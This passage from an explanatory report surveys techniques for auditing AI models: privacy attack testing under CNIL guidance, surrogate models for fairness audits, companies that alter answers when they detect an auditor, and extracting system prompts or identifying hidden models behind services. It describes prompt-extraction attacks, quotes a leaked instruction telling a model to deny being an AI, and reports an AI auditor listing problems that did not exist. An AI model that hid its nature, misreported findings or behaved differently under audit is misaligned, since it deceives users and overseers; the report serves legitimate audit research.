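| No formal guarantee, such as differential privacy | Training puts no proven limit on one person's influence |
| Fine-tuning on personal data | The model can also memorize data at this stage |
| A model that generates content | Its output may reproduce training data |
| Successful published attacks on similar models | Someone already has a method that might work |

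According to the CNIL, one indicator can be enough reason to run attack tests. It gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer risk from patients' locations, medical histories and habits. Some areas have few patients in the data, so those patients' records are unusual, and an attacker might use the model's predictions to find out whether one of them has cancer.

However, the CNIL says that a company can't skip the tests just because it finds no indicators, or because a quick check, such as prompting a chatbot for a specific passage, finds nothing.

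The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. When an attack succeeds, the company has to determine what type of personal data the attack extracted. The company can then stop testing and assume that every type of data in the model is equally easy to extract, or keep testing to find out how the risk differs between types.

The CNIL illustrates this choice with a hospital that wants a language model to help doctors write consultation reports. The hospital trains the model on public text, then fine-tunes it on medical reports in which pseudonyms replace the patients' identities. In the first round of tests, simple queries extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the medical reports.

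The model is therefore not anonymous, and no later test can change that. If the hospital stops here, it must treat the medical reports as if simple queries could extract them too, and protect the model accordingly. If it continues with harder attacks, it may find that the reports are much harder to extract than the public text. That could justify lighter safeguards, because leaking public information usually does less harm than leaking someone's medical history. The extra tests can only help the hospital estimate the risk to its patients, and even many failed attacks wouldn't prove that the model had memorized none of their reports. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* lists further guidance on non-anonymous models among the CNIL's plans.

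A company whose model fails the tests can instead put the model inside a system that restricts access or filters the output, and argue that the use of the system falls outside the GDPR. The CNIL requires attack tests on the system in every such case. Users must also be unable to obtain the model, or recover it from the system's answers, by any means reasonably likely to be used. As in the copyright cases, a filter doesn't remove anything from the model, so anyone who obtains the model without the filter could still extract the data.

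The CNIL warns that a model's resistance to one type of attack doesn't show that it would resist another. For example, a model might never repeat a patient's record but still respond to it so confidently that a membership test can reveal that the record was in the training data.

### A shared set of tests

Many companies would struggle to run these tests on their own. When the CNIL launched a project to help them, it explained in *PANAME* (2025) that research on privacy attacks is scattered, researchers' code often needs a lot of work before a company can use it, and no common framework exists for writing the tests. PANAME, short for Privacy Auditing of AI Models, is a software library meant to solve these problems.

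Four French public bodies and programs share the work. PEReN, a government center of expertise on digital platforms, is mainly responsible for writing the software. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributes its knowledge of attacks. IPoP, a privacy research project led by the computer science institute Inria, provides the scientific direction. The CNIL manages the project and handles the legal side.

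In early 2026 the partners called for volunteers to test the library. The call, CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), was open to public and private organizations in the EU and offered no payment. After a workshop in April, all accepted volunteers could test the library on their own models, and the partners could then invite the most active ones to a second, more thorough round.

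The application form shows that these testers have much more access than an outside auditor. In it, the CNIL asked whether they could supply the model's internal values, such as its loss, and the shadow models that many membership tests need. The CNIL also pointed out that the tests may themselves count as processing personal data, since a successful test extracts such data. It made each participant legally responsible for its own tests and told participants not to base decisions about individuals on the results.

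The partners released the first version of PANAME on December 7, 2026, as Lausson (2026) reported in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*. About thirty companies had tried it by then, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The library includes membership inference, attribute inference and data reconstruction attacks, and works with black-box or white-box access. It guides the user through connecting to the model, preparing the data, running the attacks, calculating the risk and producing a report. The partners plan a scientific challenge and, in early 2027, a hands-on workshop. They caution that a negative result can't definitively exclude a leak.

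A common library should make test results easier to compare, and companies will find it harder to claim that testing was impractical. But the reports will only be as reliable as the attacks they are based on.

### Different attacks find different records

*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined how consistent membership tests are. It compared seven well-known tests on classification models, using three image datasets, one of shopping records and one of hospital records. Most of the tests involve some randomness, for instance in how the tester divides the data for the shadow models. Wang and colleagues ran each test six times with different random choices, at a false positive rate of 10% each time.

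To compare two runs, they took the set of training records that each run correctly identified, A and B, and calculated the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = (number of records in both A and B) / (number of records in A or B or both).

An index of 1 means the runs found the same records, and 0 means they shared none. Apart from the one test with no randomness, repeated runs of the same test had an average index below 0.4. If two runs found 100 records each, an index of 0.4 would mean they shared 57.

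Different tests also often found different records. Even when Wang and colleagues counted every record that a test found in any of its six runs, the overlap index between two tests was generally below 0.4 on their main image dataset. When they counted only the records found in all six runs, it was generally below 0.1. At that level, two tests that each found 100 records in all six runs would share about 18 at most.

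Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance. At a false positive rate of 10%, even a test that flagged records at random would flag 10% of the training records, and different ones each time. A record that only one run identifies may therefore not be meaningfully exposed. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, most of the tests consistently identified fewer than 10 of about 15,000 training images across runs.

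But luck can't explain everything, because combining the tests made them much more accurate. Wang and colleagues took the four tests that became more precise with repetition and combined their runs in three ways. In the strictest version, a record counts as found if all six runs of at least one test flag it. The middle version requires a majority of a test's runs, and the loosest requires one run of any test. If the combined tests had found members only by luck, they would also have flagged more non-members and done no better at a fixed false positive rate. The table shows the share of training images they found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

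| Images | Best single run | All six runs of a test | Majority of a test's runs | Any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.2% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 7.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The gains were large on the first two datasets and small on the third. On the CIFAR-100 model, the best single test found about one in seven of the images that the strictest combination found. Wang and colleagues say that existing privacy toolkits typically run each test once and report an average result, which can make a model look safer than it is.

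This matters because the EDPB's standard requires the risk to be insignificant for every person in the data. The average risk can be low even if a few people's records are easy to identify, and one run of one test may miss those records. A company that uses PANAME should therefore run several kinds of attack, each several times, and report both the averages and the number of records that any attack reliably exposed.

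The combined method would be expensive to run on large models. With four tests and six runs each, it took about 3,500 minutes on a graphics processor for a small image classifier. With three runs each, it achieved the same result in about 1,700 minutes. Few companies could afford to train shadow models for a large language model. The study didn't test language models, so its figures don't apply to them directly. Attacks on language models would probably disagree too, partly because different attacks measure different aspects of a model's behavior.

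### Scores for synthetic data

Some organizations avoid sharing real records by training a model to generate artificial ones with similar statistics. A hospital, for example, might publish a table of invented patients. Such synthetic data can still reveal something about the people whose records trained the model, and how to measure that risk is disputed.

The simplest scores measure the distance between each synthetic record and the most similar real record in the training data. If synthetic records are typically no closer to the training data than to other real records that were not used to train the generator, the tester concludes that the generator hasn't copied anyone's record. This method takes little computation and requires no assumptions about what an attacker knows.

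However, distance is a poor measure of what an attacker can learn. If a table of 10,000 synthetic patients includes a near-copy of one real patient with a rare disease, the typical distance hardly changes, but that patient's data is exposed. The score can also suggest a leak where there is none. In a table with only age, sex and city, many synthetic records will match real people by coincidence and reveal nothing about them.

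Attack-based scores measure what an attacker can learn. Anonymeter, an open-source tool, runs attacks that correspond to three questions in older European guidance on anonymization, which the EDPB still tells authorities to consider. Can someone single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer something new about them? The tool runs each attack on people whose records went into the generator and on a control group whose records did not. If the attack succeeds for a share T of the first group and C of the control group, the risk is

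(T − C) / (1 − C).

Suppose an attacker correctly guesses the income bracket of 40% of the people in the training data and 25% of the control group. The attacker could get 25% right from general patterns, such as higher incomes in a certain district. The risk from including someone's record is therefore (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 20%. Distance scores can't separate general knowledge from personal exposure in this way.

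According to Anonymeter's developers, the CNIL's technical experts saw no reason why the tool could not effectively assess the three criteria. The experts also said that organizations should use the scores to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This endorses the method but doesn't certify any dataset as anonymous.

Attack-based scores are the better evidence, because the law concerns what someone could learn about a person. But like tests on models, they cover only the attacks in the tool and the knowledge its user assumed an attacker would have. An average over many people can also hide one person who is exposed. A low score for a synthetic table doesn't show that the generator is anonymous, since someone with access to the generator could attack it directly. The CNIL warns that its criteria for AI models don't automatically apply to other kinds of anonymization.

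### When a better attack appears

A regulator can infer from a passed test that certain attacks, carried out in a certain way, did not extract personal data from one version of a model. As with audits of differential privacy, the result is more convincing if the same attacks are known to work on similar models. A company could demonstrate this by adding invented records, repeated many times, to the training data for a copy of the model and showing that its attacks can find them. Differential privacy would offer stronger assurance, because its limit also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

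Without such a guarantee, a model may stop counting as anonymous even if nobody changes it. The CNIL therefore recommends that companies regularly recheck their analysis as attacks improve. If someone extracts personal data, the company should prevent further extraction, find out whether anyone has exploited the weakness, and consider whether it has had a data breach. If a breach is likely to put people at risk, the company must report it to the CNIL within 72 hours, and if the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. In serious cases, the CNIL may require the company to retrain or withdraw the model.

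The CNIL says the company may still escape liability if its analysis was sufficient and well documented, if an unforeseeable advance in technology made the extraction possible, and if the company then responded properly. This gives companies a good reason to test thoroughly and keep records. It also means that the people in the training data bear part of the risk, since their information is exposed whether or not anyone is liable. The GDPR may now also apply to other businesses that built products on the model. Withdrawing the model doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

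Much will depend on which attacks count as unforeseeable. Extraction attacks have improved steadily since the 2020 work on GPT-2, and the CNIL tells companies to consider techniques that are still in development. A company that tested only against the previous year's attacks would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen a better one.

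## Can an imitation of a model stand in for the original in an audit?

Auditors sometimes care more about how a model makes decisions than about its training data. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may suspect that a lender's model treats people from her neighborhood more harshly. If the lender won't let anyone see the model, an auditor can use model extraction to build an imitation, called a surrogate, and inspect how the surrogate works.

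The auditor first collects the model's decisions, either by sending it made-up applicants or by using its past decisions about real people. She then trains a simpler model, called a surrogate, to give the same answers. This might be a decision tree. She tests the surrogate on cases she held back, and its fidelity is the share of its answers that match the original model's. Finally, she examines the surrogate for bias or hidden rules.

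A surrogate can produce the same outputs as the original model while using a different rule. Suppose a lender rejects everyone under 25, and in the decisions an auditor has collected, those applicants are also the only ones who moved house in the past year. A surrogate that rejects recent movers would match every collected decision, but an auditor who relied on it would miss the age discrimination. She can't tell the two rules apart from the collected decisions alone, but if she can query the lender's model, she can submit an application from a 24-year-old who hasn't moved.

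### Reconstructing secret scores

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) uses collected decisions from the audited system. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the method trains one model to imitate that system and another on a public dataset, then compares the two. If the public data records what actually happened to people, the comparison can show, for instance, that the system gives prior arrests more weight than the outcomes justify.

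The systems Tan and colleagues studied included COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Their statistical test suggested that the public data on COMPAS lacked information the tool uses, so no surrogate trained on that data could fully explain its scores.

The data came from the news organization ProPublica, which published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, in 2016. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. Black defendants also tended to get higher scores even after ProPublica adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later offenses. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) write in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* that findings like these prompted calls for regular independent audits.

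In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) disputed ProPublica's adjusted result. They partially reconstructed COMPAS from ProPublica's data and concluded that the score does not depend linearly on age, although the tool's developer had said it does. After they subtracted the curve they found for age, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race, except through criminal history. ProPublica had made different assumptions about age, and because the Black defendants in the data were younger on average, a mistake about age can look like an effect of race.

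The reconstruction doesn't refute ProPublica's finding about error rates, which came from comparing the scores with what defendants later did and doesn't depend on how COMPAS calculates them. Rudin and colleagues replied that a model using only age would be just as unfair by that measure. They couldn't see most of the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, so they couldn't rule out that the tool uses something closely related to race.

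In Germany, campaigners who wanted to understand the scores of SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency, had to collect the decisions themselves. SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people. In 2018, the nonprofits AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany asked people to request their own credit records and donate them. The nonprofits hoped to model the scoring algorithm or even reverse-engineer it, according to Techdirt's *Crowdfunded OpenSCHUFA Project Wants To Reverse-Engineer Germany's Main Credit-Scoring Algorithm* (2018). More than 3,000 people donated their data. Journalists from Spiegel Online and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analyzed about 2,000 of the reports, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*.

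One of the main findings, according to Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, was that many people had bad scores without any negative entries. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the scores favored older people, women and people who moved less often. The journalists also found four versions of the score, which could rate the same person very differently.

The donors were volunteers, so they may not have been typical of people with a SCHUFA score. The journalists had only the donated reports, so they couldn't change one fact about a person to see how the score changed. People who move often may differ from others in many ways, so the link between moving and lower scores doesn't show that the formula penalizes moving. The disagreement between versions is stronger evidence, because the scores compared are for the same person. The findings may no longer apply, because SCHUFA overhauled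 its scoring method on March 17, 2026, according to *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas, 2026).

### A blinded test with planted flaws

An auditor who can query the model freely can do much better. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how much better. They used data from a large stroke trial to train eight models that predict death or disability. They made 24 copies, planted one flaw in each, and mixed them with the eight clean models. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or made the predicted risk jump at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age.

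The auditor was an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It audited each model three times, seeing only that model's predictions, and wrote a surrogate each time. These surrogates had an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for simpler ones that the researchers fitted. R² measures how much of the variation in the original's risk scores (here, on a log-odds scale) the surrogate reproduces, not the percentage of decisions that match.

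GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. A program the researchers wrote to look for these kinds of flaws found all 24. GPT-6 Astra's three misses all came from the same model, a logistic regression with the smallest of the reversed effects. The surrogates matched logistic regressions more closely on average than any other type of model, so high fidelity did not guarantee that the auditor would notice the flaw.

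GPT-6 Astra also raised many false alarms. The researchers could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60% of these failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failures described something real but small, such as a slight step in a model that makes all its predictions in steps. But 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of about 17 problems per run on clean models and 10 on flawed ones, so a long list is not a sign of a flawed model. Liu and Yang suggest that a program should check each reported problem on the original model before a person reads it.

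The test was easier than many real audits because the instructions listed the three kinds of problem to look for and the planted flaws were large. The underestimated subgroups each made up 6% to 13% of the patients, and a smaller group would have been easier to miss.

### When 99% agreement is not enough

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them from members of a small religious community. The lender rejects all 100, even though they meet the income threshold it uses to decide every other application. A surrogate that has learned only the income rule agrees with the lender on the other 9,900 applications, so its fidelity is 99%, but it approves all 100 members of the community. An auditor who studied only the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the lender had approved them.

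If a surrogate disagrees with the original on a share d of all cases, and a group makes up a share g of the cases, the surrogate's approval rate for that group can be wrong by as much as

d / g,

up to a maximum of 100%. In the example, both shares are 1%, so the surrogate can be completely wrong about the group. For a group that makes up 10% of cases, the same fidelity would limit the error to 10 percentage points.

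Yan and Zhang (2022) use this reasoning in *Active Fairness Auditing* to work out how accurate a copy has to be. To estimate the difference in approval rates between two groups to within ε, the copy may disagree with the original on at most ε times the smaller group's share of cases. For a group of 1% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 0.05% of cases, so the copy needs a fidelity of 99.95%. An auditor can ease this requirement by collecting extra decisions about the small group and reporting fidelity for each group separately, but only if she already suspects which group to examine.

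Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in *Audit Me If You Can*. They trained a language model to detect hate speech, corrupting its training labels so that it performed worse on comments about Black people than on comments about white people, with an AUC gap of about 0.14. They then trained a surrogate on the model's answers. The surrogate's scores were close to the original's after a few hundred queries, but its estimate of the gap matched the original's gap only after roughly 500 to 750 queries. Before that, the estimate often had the right direction but was far off in size.

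### Hiding a rule in a faithful copy

A surrogate can mislead its reader even if it matches every decision the original model makes. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, imagine a bank that lends to elves with high salaries and never to ogres. A regulator requires the bank to explain its decisions with a decision tree trained on them, and limits the tree's depth to keep it readable. Two trees describe the bank's rule perfectly. One splits on species first, which makes the discrimination obvious, while the other splits on salary first, which makes it less obvious.

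A standard algorithm chooses the question that best separates approvals from rejections. It gives each group of applicants that a question creates a Gini index,

1 − p² − (1 − p)²,

where p is the share of the group that the bank approved. The index is 0 if the bank treated everyone in the group alike and 0.5 if it approved exactly half. The algorithm averages the index over the groups, weighted by their size, and starts with the question that has the lowest average.

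Suppose six of ten applicants are elves and the other four are ogres. Three elves and two ogres have high salaries, and the bank approves only the three elves with high salaries. Splitting the applicants by salary gives a weighted Gini impurity of 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.24, and splitting them by species gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30. The tree splits by salary first because that gives the lower impurity.

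Wilhelm and Zweig prove a general version of this. If the bank requires a favorable value on every attribute, and the attributes are statistically independent, the tree splits first on the attribute with the fewest favorable values in the sample. A bank that picks the sample can include so many elves that the tree splits on species last. If the tree's depth is limited, species may then not appear in it at all.

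The trick can still work if the regulator picks the sample. If 20% of the applicants are ogres and the bank uses five attributes, it can approve up to about 33% (0.8⁵) of all applicants while the tree still tests species last.

Wilhelm and Zweig point out that the regulator can catch this bank without a surrogate by comparing approval rates, since the rate for ogres is zero. They also consider a subtler bank that lends to everyone with a high salary, to nobody with a low one, and only to elves in between. With equal numbers of elves and ogres, the tree won't split on species first even if half of all applicants are in the middle band. But the approval rate for elves would then be 50 percentage points higher than for ogres, so comparing the rates would expose this bank too.

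### Companies that prepare for the audit

A comparison of approval rates is only useful if the company shows the auditor its real decisions. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study a company that recognizes the auditor's queries and changes just enough answers to make the groups look equal, while ordinary users get the original decisions. A surrogate trained on the answers given to the auditor would copy the altered decisions instead of the ones users get.

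A company might change its answers during an audit to make groups look equal, which usually makes some answers wrong. One proposed way to detect this is for the auditor to use cases for which she already knows the correct answers. If the company's error rate is higher than a good model's should be, she has reason to suspect manipulation. She must keep her cases private, because a company that knew which answers she expected could choose ones that look both fair and accurate.

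The defense worked only partly in experiments with US census data and photographs of celebrities. The company could conceal differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. With up to 5,000 queries, the amount it could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings, where the model judged whether a person was smiling. That task is easy, so a good model makes few mistakes and extra ones stand out. On harder tasks, honest models also make many mistakes, so a dishonest company's extra ones are harder to notice. The method also can't detect this manipulation if the correct answers in the auditor's data show no difference between the groups.

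A company may instead give the auditor a selected sample of its records. Lafargue and colleagues tested how much a company could raise its disparate impact ratio this way. The ratio is the lower of two groups' approval rates divided by the higher, and regulations often require it to be at least 0.8. In their scenario, a supervisory authority with access to all the records runs seven statistical tests to check whether the sample is representative. The table shows the highest ratio that a manipulated sample reached while passing all seven.

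| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% of records | Sample of 20% of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| US census, income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| US census, public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank account fraud (synthetic) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A small random sample can differ a lot from the full data by chance, so a manipulated sample is hard to tell from a random one. Manipulation is harder to hide in a larger sample. These figures assume that the company knows which tests the authority will run and can try many samples, so they are close to a worst case. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the company choose the sample.

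### Measuring only the gap

An auditor who only wants to know whether approval rates differ between two groups may not need a surrogate. She can query the model about randomly chosen people from each group and compare the rates. About 770 people per group are enough to estimate the difference to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however complicated the model is and even if one group makes up only 1% of applicants. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people.

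Random sampling doesn't stop the company from changing its model after the audit. Yan and Zhang call an estimate "manipulation-proof" if it would still be accurate for any model that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. Their auditor knows the model's family, such as linear models, and tracks every model in that family that fits the answers so far. She can stop once all these models have nearly the same difference in approval rates, even if they disagree about many individuals.

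This can take fewer queries than identifying the model. The version that needs the fewest queries requires too much computation to be practical, so Yan and Zhang also designed one that needs less computation and only moderately more queries. Both versions assume that the company answered honestly during the audit.

Hartmann and colleagues use a related method for language models. They train two surrogates that both fit the audited model's answers so far, one with the largest gap between groups they can find and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between the two. The auditor then queries the model on the texts where the surrogates disagree most, which narrows the range. The table compares the average number of queries that this method and group-balanced random sampling needed to bring the error in the estimated AUC gap below a target.

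| System | Target error | Two surrogates | Balanced random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector with planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Hate speech detector with planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |

The query savings are large for the detector but less useful for GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. Its true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate with an error of 0.05 could even point to the wrong group. The true gap also fell outside the calculated range more often for this model, which differs more from the small surrogates. Each run also takes four to six hours on a graphics processor, so the method uses fewer queries but more computation.

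All of these methods give the auditor individual decisions, which she or someone else could use to copy the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026) raise this concern about Yan and Zhang's queries in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. In their alternative, the auditor submits one person from each group and the company returns only the difference between the two decisions. For two groups, the answer is 1 if the model approves only the first person, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if it treats them alike. Averaged over random pairs, these answers give the difference in approval rates, because

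E[h(X₁) − h(X₂)] = E[h(X₁)] − E[h(X₂)],

where h is the model's decision (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) and X₁ and X₂ are people from the two groups.

The auditor can't tell from an answer of 0 whether the model approved both people or rejected both. An answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions, so the method hides only part of the model's behavior, and hides less if the model often treats the two groups differently. Even partial secrecy could matter to a company that objects to an audit because it would expose trade secrets. The auditor can also use the answers to see where the gap is largest, for example at certain ages or incomes, which is one of the main reasons to build a surrogate.

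Ajarra and Basu also tested a version for dishonest companies, which asks about several similar pairs and takes the most common answer. In one experiment with COMPAS data, the simulated company tampered with answers at a rate of 40%, and the average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The method assumes that similar pairs usually get the same answer and that the company falsifies any given answer less than half the time. A company that lied more consistently could defeat it. Outsiders using a company's public service would get ordinary decisions rather than differences, so a regulator would probably have to require the company to answer this kind of query.

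## Can queries reveal which model and which instructions a service uses?

A chatbot's answers depend on the underlying model and on the system prompt, a set of instructions that the service's operator adds before the user's first message. These instructions can set the chatbot's tone or tell it which sources to trust. Users usually can't see them, and they have to rely on the operator to tell them which model they are using. A surrogate that imitates a model's decisions doesn't reveal the model's identity or the system prompt, but outsiders have sometimes learned such details by querying the service.

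### Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat credits screenshots of it to an X user called Wyatt Walls. The Decoder (2025) first reported the instruction as unconfirmed, then updated its report when xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed it. According to Fortune (2025), Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed it after users pointed it out. Latin Times quotes him as saying that Musk was not involved and that xAI leaves its system prompts unprotected so that users can see them.

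Babuschkin's confirmation establishes what the instruction was, but his account is the only public evidence of who ordered it. A system prompt can't show who wrote it or why.

Grok's instructions caused another dispute that July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that xAI had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Users blamed the change for a political shift in Grok's answers. But a model may not follow an instruction, or may have given the same answers without it. To show that the instruction caused the shift, an auditor would have to ask the same model the same political questions many times, both with the instruction and without it.

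### Real prompts and invented ones

A model asked for its system prompt may make one up. Language models are good at writing plausible text, and instructions for a helpful assistant are easy to imitate.

One way to spot an invented prompt is to check whether repeated attempts agree. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) tested this on 11 models, using secret prompts that the researchers knew. They trained a separate model to compare each answer with the others and estimate how much of the secret prompt it contained. When this estimate was above 90%, the extracted prompt was correct more than 90% of the time for most models.

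That experiment always had a real prompt to find, but in *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 41 commercial models without knowing what prompts they had, if any. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar enough answers, and they succeeded with all 41 models. Only 2% of the recovered prompts were word for word, and 68% contained little more than a basic identity and general guidelines, such as being helpful and honest. A model trained to describe itself that way might give the same answer every time without any system prompt. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

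To check whether a service's output reveals a hidden instruction, an auditor can send the same requests to the same model without a system prompt. If the model produces the same text, that text isn't evidence of a hidden instruction. This check is possible with an open-weight model, and with a commercial model if its developer lets customers write the whole system prompt.

Agreement is also more convincing when people obtain the same unusual wording without having seen each other's results. Once a supposed prompt circulates online, later models may learn it from their training data.

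The best confirmation of a recovered prompt comes from outside the model's answers. Zheng and colleagues compared a prompt recovered from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with text that others had found in the installed software. They scored 0.94 for similarity, where 1 is the maximum. A prompt recovered from Grok scored 0.89 against the version xAI had published. But these scores compare overall meaning, so they can stay high even if one sentence is missing or wrong, and the February 2025 Grok case concerned a single sentence. An auditor who wants to accuse a company over one instruction therefore needs its exact wording, and preferably behavior that matches it. If Grok was following the instruction in that case, it would have left out sources critical of Musk and Trump but not similar sources about other public figures.

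Collections of leaked prompts need the same checks. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined system prompts from 88 commercial products, taken from six public collections of leaked or officially disclosed prompts. Three experts agreed that 34 of the products (38.6%) had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests, such as "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." To check the prompts' authenticity, the researchers compared different collections' versions of the same product's prompt and asked the maintainers how they had gathered them. Matching versions are good evidence only if the collections didn't copy from each other. The 38.6% isn't an industry-wide rate, because the sample includes only products whose prompts had become public.

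A recovered prompt can also help identify the model. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito set up 60 test services using six models. They ran each recovered prompt on all six and chose the model whose answers most resembled the service's. They were right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

### The Reflection 70B affair

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B and called it "the world's top open-source model." He said it was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with additional training. VentureBeat (2024) reported that independent testers could not reproduce its scores. Shumer also gave some people access to a private online version, which performed much better than the downloadable one. Some users concluded that the private version was just passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

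A Hugging Face discussion opened by the user gileneo lists their evidence, including answers in which the model appeared to be Claude, a system message it output, and the way it split text into tokens. Another participant objected that the evidence came from a broken connection through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and that nobody could reproduce it.

A model's own statement about its identity is weak evidence. Zheng and colleagues found that 11 of the 41 models they tested named the wrong developer, and five of those named OpenAI. Six of the 11 never gave the right answer, however the researchers asked. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) classifies such mistakes, which also include giving the wrong version or claiming another model's abilities. One likely cause is that models train on text written by other chatbots. An operator can also tell a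 model to use any name.

Reflection 70B might therefore have called itself Claude just because its training data included text from Claude. The token evidence was potentially stronger, because different developers' models usually split text into tokens differently, and training Llama on Claude's answers wouldn't normally change how it splits text.

Nearly a month later, Sahil Chaudhary published a post-mortem. His company, Glaive, had supplied training data and run the private version. VentureBeat (2024) reported that he denied using Claude, though he could reproduce some of the Claude-like behavior. He blamed a bug for some of the inflated scores and lowered the result on MATH, a mathematics test, from 79.7% to 70.8%. Skeptics replied that he could have used that month to train a new model that behaved the same way.

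The files he released let anyone test that model, but they can't show what the private version was running in September. Saved answers from that version would have been much better evidence, because testers could have compared them with answers from Claude and Llama.

### Comparing a service with a reference model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model it claims to use. Even the same model gives varying answers, so she collects several per prompt and compares the two sets. The similarity k of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The test then calculates

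D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where E is an average, p and p′ are answers from the reference model, and q and q′ are answers from the service, all to the same prompt. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two service answers at 14, and one of each at 9. Then D = 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. If both sets came from the same model with the same settings, the three averages would be equal apart from chance, and D would be close to zero.

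To find out how large D can get by chance, the auditor draws both sets from the reference model and repeats the calculation many times. She can measure the false positive rate this way because the null hypothesis is that the service runs the reference model, and she has that model.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for altered versions of a model. Some of these versions had watermarks, and others were quantized, meaning their parameters had been rounded to save computing power. The test always detected a swap to a different model, except between some Llama models, where it succeeded about 75% of the time.

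Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. They set the false positive rate at 1%, so chance alone would produce fewer than one flag on average. A flag shows that a service's answers differ from the reference, but not why. The provider might have quantized the model, made a mistake in its software or used a different model. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, cofounded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

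In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5. They found 17 resellers, whose services appeared in 187 research papers, and tested 24 models offered by three of them. Their main method matched each model's answers to the closest entry in a library of known models. For 11 of the 24, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. Two models advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On six services the researchers built themselves, the method wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time.

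The closest match may be wrong, especially if the real model isn't in the library. Even a correct match doesn't show that the service is faithful. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers could not establish the cause.

### When an honest service fails the test

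A hidden system prompt can make an honest service look as if it has switched models. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added three different system messages to each of five models without changing the models. The test by Gao and colleagues detected a difference in 10 of the 15 cases, including three in which the message was a single space. The answers had changed, but an auditor who took this as proof of a different model would have falsely accused the service.

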